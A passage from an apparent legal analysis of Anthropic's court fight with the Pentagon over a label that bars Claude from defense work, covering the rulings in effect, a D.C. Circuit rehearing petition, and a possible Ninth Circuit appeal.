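Both rulings are in effect for now. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defense work, as Huamani reported. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other federal agencies, and with military contractors on work unrelated to the Pentagon. It does little to help Anthropic as a defense supplier, because the label that the Washington court left in place still keeps the company out of the defense market.

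On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the decision conflicts with Lin's. That is fair for the retaliation and due process rulings, but Katsas took care to avoid a conflict over the statutes. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that a group of Catholic theologians and several former security officials, including former CIA director and defense secretary Leon Panetta, supported the request.

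The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. But three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most such requests. Granting the request would not by itself lift the label. The full court could also adopt Henderson's reading of Section 4713 and rule for Anthropic without addressing why Hegseth acted.

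An appeal against Lin's August ruling would go to the Ninth Circuit, whose judges would review her summary judgment afresh and decide whether a reasonable factfinder could accept the government's account of its motive. Government lawyers could point out that two federal appeals judges have already accepted that account. Anthropic could reply that those judges reviewed only one of the three measures, under a law that made the refusal a sufficient reason for it. WIRED expected years of appeals in both cases, according to Bot Mutiny.
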